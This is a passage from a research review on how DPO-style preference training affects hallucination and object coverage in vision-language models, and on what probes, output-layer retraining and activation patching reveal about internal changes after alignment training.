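One of the smallest datasets in this area is RLHF-V, for which people corrected about 1,400 answers by a vision-language model. Yang and colleagues list the AMBER coverage of the model trained on it as 46.1%, compared with 51.9% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. However, Sarker, Sultan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hallucination Mitigation for Large Vision-Language Models via Implicit Feature Stabilization* that RLHF-V started from a different model, Muffin, so the difference between the two figures doesn't measure the effect of the corrections.

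Sarker and colleagues ran a fairer test of the same kind of data by training LLaVA-1.6-7B on 2,000 RLHF-V pairs, once with ordinary DPO and once with their own method, INFUSE. INFUSE first trains the model to represent a picture almost the same way when parts of it are masked, and to move its answers towards the corrected ones. It then trains the model to match pictures with their descriptions and to imitate the corrected answers, as in SFT.

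Yang and colleagues' method, OPA-DPO, trained a model on 4,800 examples. The model wrote answers, and GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that reads images, corrected them with as few changes as possible. The team first used SFT to train the model on the corrected answers and on reference answers, because DPO has trouble teaching an answer that has an extremely low probability under the reference model. They then applied DPO with an image comparison like mDPO's.

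Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim (2025) extended the idea behind mDPO in *LPOI*. They identified an important object in each picture, hid it in several steps, and trained the model to assign the same answer a lower probability as more of the object was hidden. They used 10,000 examples from the same source as Wang and colleagues.

All four teams reported results on AMBER:

| Training | Examples | Starting model | Wrong objects | Coverage |
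|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 10,000 | Bunny-3B | 9.8% → 7.9% | 75.6% → 74.1% |
| mDPO | 10,000 | Bunny-3B | 9.8% → 4.9% | 75.6% → 67.4% |
| DPO | 10,000 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.4% → 6.5% | 51.8% → 55.1% |
| mDPO | 10,000 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.4% → 4.4% | 51.8% → 52.4% |
| LPOI | 10,000 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.7% → 4.3% | 49.8% → 51.9% |
| LPOI | 10,000 | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 6.3% → 3.9% | 51.0% → 52.9% |
| SFT stage of OPA-DPO | 4,800 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.7% → 5.6% | 51.6% → 52.8% |
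| OPA-DPO, complete | 4,800 | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.7% → 2.2% | 51.6% → 47.9% |
| DPO | 2,000 | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 8.3% → 6.3% | 61.0% → 57.1% |
| INFUSE | 2,000 | LLaVA-1.6-7B | 8.3% → 3.1% | 61.0% → 68.1% |

mDPO and LPOI have the best case for improved use of the image, at least on the LLaVA models. They made far fewer mistakes without mentioning fewer of the objects in the picture, so stopping early can't explain the gain. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues also retrained mDPO themselves on both LLaVA models and got similar results, which makes a lucky run unlikely.

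The results are harder to interpret when hallucination and coverage both fall, as they did for mDPO on Bunny, OPA-DPO, and DPO on 2,000 pairs. Some of those gains must reflect omission, and only a comparison at equal coverage could show how much. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their model became "slightly conservative" and may leave out ambiguous details. On a set of yes-or-no questions, the share of its "yes" answers that were correct rose from 89.1% to 95.6%, but its overall accuracy fell from 84.9% to 82.6%.

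Including an image comparison in the loss doesn't guarantee good coverage either. When Yang and colleagues removed the comparison from their loss, coverage rose from 47.9% to 50.7%, though wrong objects also rose, from 2.2% to 5.1%. Without the comparison, the model also got stuck repeating itself on 16% of the pictures, so the comparison was useful for other reasons.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seems to protect coverage. In OPA-DPO, coverage rose slightly after SFT on corrected answers and fell only after DPO was added. In INFUSE, coverage was 60.2% after the first stage, slightly below the starting model, and rose only in the second stage, which includes SFT on the corrected answers. INFUSE had similar benefits in LLaVA-1.5-7B and in the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, where coverage rose from 62.3% to 67.4% and wrong objects fell from 5.9% to 2.9%. These results are impressive for 2,000 pairs, but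 they are only weak evidence about DPO because INFUSE uses the pairs differently.

### Is DPO blind to context?

Ko, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Context Blindness in DPO*, make a broader claim, that DPO doesn't teach models to use helpful context. Their training examples have an image, a question, two answers and an accurate caption $c$ of the image. They measured how much the caption strengthens the model's preference for the better answer:

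$$\text{gain}=\beta\,\big[s(y_w\mid m,c)-s(y_l\mid m,c)\big]-\beta\,\big[s(y_w\mid m)-s(y_l\mid m)\big]$$

For DPO and two of its variants, the gain was close to zero. Models with a higher gain tended to hallucinate less, so Ko and colleagues added a term to the loss that rewards a larger gain. They also applied DPO to the examples without captions, because otherwise the model could increase the gain just by getting worse without a caption.

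Ko and colleagues removed a piece of text but kept the image, so the experiment can't show that DPO ignores images. A gain near zero could even be a good sign, because if a model can already identify from the image that the bus is yellow, a caption with that information shouldn't change its preference much.

Ko and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on about 8,600 pairs and measured how many of its answers mentioned an object that wasn't in the image. The starting model's rate was 52.7%. Ordinary DPO, without captions, cut it to 27.4%, DPO with captions to 5.9%, and the new loss to 4.8%. Nearly all the improvement over ordinary DPO came from adding captions to the training data, and the new loss contributed about one point. They didn't report how many of the objects actually in the images each model mentioned, so much of the drop could come from models mentioning fewer objects overall.

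### Pairs made by altering the picture

*P²-DPO* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) made the pairs differently. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote both answers. It was given the picture and an enlarged crop of the region that mattered for the question when writing the chosen answer, and the picture with that region partly erased when writing the rejected one. Other pairs contrasted answers to a clean picture with answers to a noisy one. No human labelled anything, and the two answers differed mainly because of how well the model could see the picture.

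They compared this with ordinary DPO on RLHF-V's human-corrected pairs, using questions about text in photos, such as the words on a sign, where the correct region of the photo is known. They measured how much more the model attended to that region than to the rest of the photo, and then how accurately it answered when it was already attending to the correct region.

| Model | Attention to the answer's region, relative to the rest | Accuracy when looking in the right place |
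|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.7 | 66.3% |
| DPO on human-corrected pairs | 15.6 | 65.7% |
| P²-DPO | 18.7 | 70.1% |

Ordinary DPO made the model look at the right region slightly more but didn't help it read what was there. Training on pairs made from altered pictures improved both. Because the accuracy figures depend on where a model looks, they may not cover exactly the same questions for each model, so a gain of four points is encouraging but not decisive.

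The model trained on altered pictures also did better than the starting model when moderate noise was added to the photos. Its F1 score on yes-or-no questions about objects was more than four points higher. F1 penalises missed objects as well as imagined ones, so answering "no" more often wouldn't reliably raise it.

None of these studies ran Lee's photo-swapping test on this method, mDPO or LPOI. The test would be easy to run, and it would show whether the models now avoid naming objects that aren't in the image by relying on the image or by learning which words tend to be wrong.

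## What does preference training change inside the model?

Accuracy scores and tests with swapped photos depend only on a model's answers. Researchers can also compare the numbers inside the model before and after training, where a change of style may look different from a gain in competence.

So far, this work suggests that training mostly changes how a model uses information it already had. But nearly all of the evidence comes from finished chat models, demonstrations or large preference sets. Only one of the main experiments, which was about swearing, trained on roughly as many pairs as a small preference dataset contains.

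### What a probe can show

A language model represents each token as a hidden state, a vector of up to several thousand numbers, and updates that vector in a few dozen layers. An output layer then turns the last hidden state into a score for every possible next token. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect some property from the hidden states. The usual kind is linear:

$$P(\text{property}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)$$

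Here $h$ is the hidden state, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and researchers fit $w$ and $b$ to labelled examples. To find out whether a model represents truth, they might give it a thousand true and false statements, fit the probe on half of them and test it on the rest.

A successful probe shows that the hidden states contain the information, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that a hidden state can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. According to *What do your logits know?* (2026), probes have recovered correct answers from models that went on to hallucinate wrong ones.

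Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested two open models, OLMo 2 and Apertus, on statements like "The city of Bokaro is not in China." In the base versions of both models, a probe separated the true statements from the false ones perfectly. Laubrock then asked the models themselves and measured how strongly each leaned towards "True". On the study's scale, 0 is guessing, 4.54 is the maximum, and a negative score means that the model leans the wrong way. OLMo 2 scored 0.80. Apertus scored −0.88, so it leaned towards the wrong answer even though the probe could detect the right one. After SFT, OLMo 2 scored 3.36 and Apertus scored 4.54.

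A probe can also detect the wrong property. When Laubrock trained one on simple statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is in India", and applied it to negated ones, it got them backwards in both base models. It had apparently learned whether the city and country belong together rather than whether the sentence is true. A failed probe is weak evidence too, because the information may be there in a form that the probe can't extract (*Representation in large language models*, 2025).

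### Retraining only the output layer

Another approach is to freeze the hidden states and find out how much of alignment a change to the output layer can reproduce. Runjin Chen and colleagues did this in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, using Llama-2 and its chat version:

1. Give the base model and the chat model the same text.
2. Freeze all of the base model's layers, including its output layer $W$, which turns the hidden state $h_t$ at position $t$ into the scores $Wh_t$.
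3. Add a correction $\Delta W$ to the output layer, so that the scores become $(W+\Delta W)h_t$.
4. Adjust $\Delta W$ until the next-token probabilities are as close as possible to the chat model's.

In symbols, the fourth step is

$$\min_{\Delta W}\;\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\Big(P_{\text{chat},t}\;\Big\|\;\operatorname{softmax}\big((W+\Delta W)\,h_t\big)\Big)$$

where softmax turns scores into probabilities and KL measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. The chat model is the only teacher, so the new output layer can't pick up knowledge from anywhere else. The team called whatever this recovered "superficial" and the remainder "deep".

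| Llama-2 version | GSM8K, 7B | TruthfulQA, 7B | GSM8K, 13B | TruthfulQA, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 6.6% | 23% |
| Base model with URIAL's prompt | 4.9% | 41% | 17.7% | 50% |
| Base model trained on LIMA's data | 5.8% | 42% | 11.4% | 51% |
| Base model with new output layer | 14.0% | 66% | 22.6% | 55% |
| Chat model | 23.0% | 68% | 32.4% | 71% |

In the 7B model, the new output layer recovered about half of the gain in maths and nearly all of the gain on TruthfulQA. In the 13B model, it recovered a little under two-thirds of the maths gain and two-thirds of the TruthfulQA gain. It did much better than training on LIMA's thousand demonstrations, except on TruthfulQA in the 13B model, where the results were close.

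The base and chat models differed most in about the first ten tokens of an answer. The new output layer nearly eliminated the difference there but was less successful later in the answer. One problem was to find the total price of several dozen donuts, cupcakes and cheesecakes. The base model left out the quantities, added the three prices per dozen and got $203. With the new output layer, it began "To find the total cost" and multiplied each price by the right quantity, but then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct total, 694.

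I don't think "superficial" is the right word for this. If the output layer had changed only style, accuracy on GSM8K would not have almost quadrupled. The frozen layers could evidently already multiply prices by quantities. The new output layer made a step-by-step opening more likely, and the frozen layers then continued from it. A few stylistic words elicited the existing ability, much as swapped tokens raised a Qwen model's score on AIME.

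A linear change can also be large. Llama-2 7B has 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state, so $\Delta W$ contains 131 million numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up about 260 megabytes, whereas Vergara-Browne and colleagues got strong scores from programs of a few kilobytes.

Superficial changes needn't be linear either. Suppose a chat model always puts its final answer in bold. A new output layer can copy this habit only if the base model's hidden states encode when the working is finished. If they don't, only a change to earlier layers can produce the habit, and this method would classify a formatting change as deep. So the nine points on GSM8K that the new output layer failed to recover could reflect reasoning, as the bakery problem suggests, but some of them could reflect habits of this kind.

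The chat model was trained on far more than a few thousand examples, so the results also can't show how the effects of a small preference dataset would divide between the two categories.

### Does DPO push in a single direction?

Copying a chat model with a new output layer shows what a simple change could achieve, but preference training may work differently. *D-STEER* (Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO does make a simple change, shifting the model's hidden states by nearly the same vector whatever the prompt. On this account, DPO changes the model's behavior but not its beliefs.

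Their argument starts from an identity for a single next token. Let $h$ be the last hidden state and $e_y$ the output layer's vector for token $y$. The score of $y$ is $h\cdot e_y$, so its probability is

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(h\cdot e_y)}{\sum_k\exp(h\cdot e_k)}$$

Now take the logarithm for the chosen token $y_w$ and for the rejected token $y_l$, and subtract. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels:

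$$\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\log\pi(y_l\mid x)=h\cdot v,\qquad v=e_{y_w}-e_{y_l}$$

For answers of one token, the DPO loss depends on the hidden state only through $h\cdot v$. With the output layer fixed, its gradient is

$$\nabla_h\mathcal{L}=-\beta\,\big(1-\sigma(z)\big)\,v$$

where $z$ is the quantity inside the $\sigma$ of the loss. The quickest way to reduce the loss is therefore to move $h$ along $v$.

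This is correct, but $v$ changes from pair to pair. In the pencil problem, the chosen answer begins with "Four" and the rejected one with "50", so $v$ is the vector for "Four" minus the vector for "50". For a question about a school bus, it might be "yellow" minus "blue". The algebra doesn't require these two vectors to point the same way. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) makes the same objection and adds that, for longer answers, the identity is exact only where the two answers first diverge. After that point, the preceding text differs between the two answers, so $h$ differs too.

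Preference training could shift the hidden states for different prompts in similar directions, because all prompts share the same weights. Raina and colleagues tested this by training Llama-2-7B with DPO on two public preference sets. For each test prompt, they calculated the difference between the last hidden state before and after training. They then compared each prompt's shift with the average shift using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Most values were between 0.92 and 0.96.

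Agreement this high would be an important result if it held up in other models. If the shift were in exactly the same direction every time, roughly the same tokens would become more or less likely on every prompt. The shift could elicit step-by-step working by making "Let's" a more likely opening, but it couldn't favour "5" on problems where the answer is 5 and "7" on problems where the answer is 7. DPO could then change a model's style and elicit abilities it already has, but it couldn't teach the model arithmetic.

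The shifts aren't exactly the same, though. At a cosine similarity of 0.94, about 12% of a shift's squared length lies in other directions, and anything specific to the problem would have to be in that part. Only a reasoning test could show how much that part matters, and the study didn't include one. It measured preference (with an LLM judge), toxicity, truthfulness and overlap with reference answers. The study also defines its direction in two ways, as the average shift and as the difference between two token vectors. The cosine test covers only the average shift, so it doesn't confirm that the identity is the cause.

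Other experiments give reasons to doubt that all preferences share one direction. Jafari and colleagues used DPO to train adapters on preferences about many concepts. They compared the resulting shifts with fixed directions for the same concepts and found that the agreement varied by concept.

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on one kind of preference and then on another. The two updates were nearly at right angles in all four settings. The paper compared adapter weights, not hidden states, so this result doesn't directly contradict D-STEER.

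In a side experiment that bears more directly on style, they made one set of preference pairs from human ratings for verbosity and another from ratings for coherence. Training on the verbosity pairs moved the model in the intended direction on 86% of new pairs, compared with 66% for the coherence pairs; 50% would mean no effect. It isn't surprising that the model learned the verbosity preference more reliably, because length enters the DPO loss so directly.

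Researchers also disagree about which layers change. Raina and colleagues found the strongest single-direction pattern in layers 22 to 30 of about 30, near the output. In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) found the effect in the middle layers, but tested only one small model on 80 pairs. Chaudhury also says the tuned version was produced by supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

### Six thousand pairs about swearing

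*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment, the closest in size to a small preference dataset. The researchers used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model, less toxic. They generated an ordinary and a toxic continuation for each of a set of Wikipedia sentences. This gave them 24,576 pairs, but training converged after about 6,000.

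After DPO, the model's toxicity score on prompts designed to provoke toxic text fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Its weights changed little, and each set had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The vectors that promote swearwords were still there, but the model activated them less. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed what the model learned in pretraining instead of removing it.

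Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) showed in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* that this explanation was incomplete. In GPT-2 and three newer models, they set only the activations of the neurons most associated with toxicity to their values after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5% and 24% of the fall in toxicity. The rest came from small changes spread over all the neurons of the same type. After DPO, slightly more than half of these neurons pushed less towards toxic text and the others pushed more, which left a net reduction.

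This spread-out change is compatible with D-STEER, because thousands of tiny changes can add up to one vector. Neither toxicity study tested whether the models got better at anything, and avoiding swearwords is largely a matter of wording. But both studies show that a tiny change in the weights can have a large effect on behaviour, so we can't tell whether training was superficial by measuring how far the weights moved.

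### Facts, truth and confidence

If training taught a model many new facts or reorganised the old ones, we might expect the places where it handles facts to change. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B by comparing each base model with an SFT version and the official Instruct version.

They used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". While the model processed the false statement, they replaced one of its hidden states with the corresponding one from the true statement. If this moved the answer from "FALSE" towards "TRUE", that hidden state was carrying the fact. Repeating this swap, called activation patching, for every token and layer gave a map of where the model handles the fact. Unlike a probe, activation patching shows that the model uses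 the information.

For Llama, the maps from before and after training correlated at about 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. The main locations clearly hadn't moved, but small changes could be missing from the maps because they set the weaker half of the range to zero.

The representation of truth hardly changed either. A probe trained on the base model's hidden states was about as accurate on the Instruct model as the Instruct model's own probe (95.9% against 94.7% on statements about cities). Their accuracies differed by less than four points on all six sets of statements. Adding the base model's truth direction to the Instruct model's hidden states also changed that model's true-or-false answers about as effectively as adding its own truth direction, so the trained model still used the old representation.

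Du and colleagues infer, however, that training develops new representations of facts alongside the old ones. Hidden states copied from the base model into the trained model almost always worked, but those copied from the trained model into the base model often failed. Training also considerably changed the direction associated with refusing a request.

It is still unclear why preference training changes the model's confidence. The team examined "entropy neurons", which make a model more or less sure of its top choice without changing which token ranks first. These were largely the same neurons before and after training, so they can't account for the change.

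The Instruct models in this study went through their developers' full training, which used far more data than a small preference dataset. If that training left the old facts in place, a few thousand preference pairs are unlikely to move them. But the maps cover only simple statements that the model could already judge, so they don't rule out that it learned new facts or got better at reasoning.

### Which stage makes the difference?

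Laubrock separated the effects of SFT from those of preference training by using models whose developers had released a copy from each training stage. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, SFT corrected the answers to negated statements, and the later stages did not improve them further.

SFT could also make answers worse. On the question of whether a person or an AI wrote a German textbook summary, OLMo 2's score fell from −0.12 to −0.50 after SFT and was −0.46 after DPO. DPO changed little in most comparisons, but on short chat messages, a version of OLMo 3 got worse mainly at the DPO stage.

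The repair to the negated statements relied partly on changes before the output layer. Laubrock built hybrids with the lower layers of the base model and the upper layers of the SFT model. When the first 16 of the 32 layers came from the base model, the repair disappeared, even though the output layer came from the SFT model. Yet a linear probe could already classify statements as true or false from the base model's hidden states, so a new output layer alone might also have repaired the answers.

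### Two thousand labels

Laubrock also ran a training experiment that comes close to showing elicitation directly, though it used demonstrations rather than preference pairs. The experiment started from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 base model, and every version trained on the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some versions also trained on 1,994 questions about whether a person or an AI had written a German news text, with either correct or random labels. The scores below use the same scale as before, where 0 means guessing.

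| Texts in the test | No authorship questions | Random labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| News similar to the training texts | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Local newspaper articles | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

After training on two thousand correct labels, the model went from guessing to distinguishing AI texts from human ones well or nearly perfectly on three kinds of text. Probes could separate the two about equally well before and after this training. So the model already had the information, and training got it to use that information in its answers.

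On chat messages, the same training made the model worse than guessing. The features that mark AI writing in news tend to mark human writing in chats. To test this explanation, Laubrock trained a probe on news in the base model and applied it to 300 chat messages. The probe's scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the model trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with the answers of the model trained on random labels. The training had apparently connected the answer to a signal already in the base model, and the answer followed that signal even where it was misleading.

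Classifiers that only counted words separated the texts at least as well as the probes did. But when Laubrock trained such a classifier on the same news and applied it to the chats, its correlation with the trained model's answers was only 0.32, so the model was probably using more than word counts.

In the control with random labels, training considerably changed the hidden states at the position where the model forms its answer, but it hardly improved the answers. The size of an internal change therefore doesn't measure how much a model has learned.

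### Telling style from elicitation

The same methods could be used on a small preference dataset. Researchers would take a model before and after DPO and collect the problems that only the new version solves on its first try. Three experiments would then help to explain the difference:

- **Imitate the style.** Train a new output layer for the old model on pairs of equally correct answers that differ only in layout. If the old model then solves the same problems, a habit of layout was enough to produce the gain.
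- **Look for the answer.** Train a probe to find the correct answer in the old model's hidden states, and compare it with a classifier that sees only the words of the problem. If the probe does clearly better, the old model had probably worked out something that it didn't use.
- **Swap the hidden states.** Copy the old model's hidden states for the words of the problem into the new model. If the new model still gets the answer right, training probably changed what the model does with the problem more than how it represents it.

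Researchers have to try the swap at many layers because the result can depend on the layer. Laubrock copied the SFT model's hidden states for a negated statement into the OLMo 2 base model. Copying them at layer 12 transferred 82% of the repair, but copying them at layer 20 or later transferred none, because by then the information was in the hidden states for the words after the statement.

If preference training changes only a model's style, checking its answers against an answer key is enough to show that. Experiments on the model's internals are more useful when accuracy has risen, because they can show whether the model already had the information before training.

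Probes work best for questions with a one-word answer. In a long maths problem, the model works out the answer as it writes, so the answer may not be in any hidden state at the start. A probe would then fail to find the answer, even in a model that solves the problem once in ten tries. Pass@k is still the better test for problems like that.
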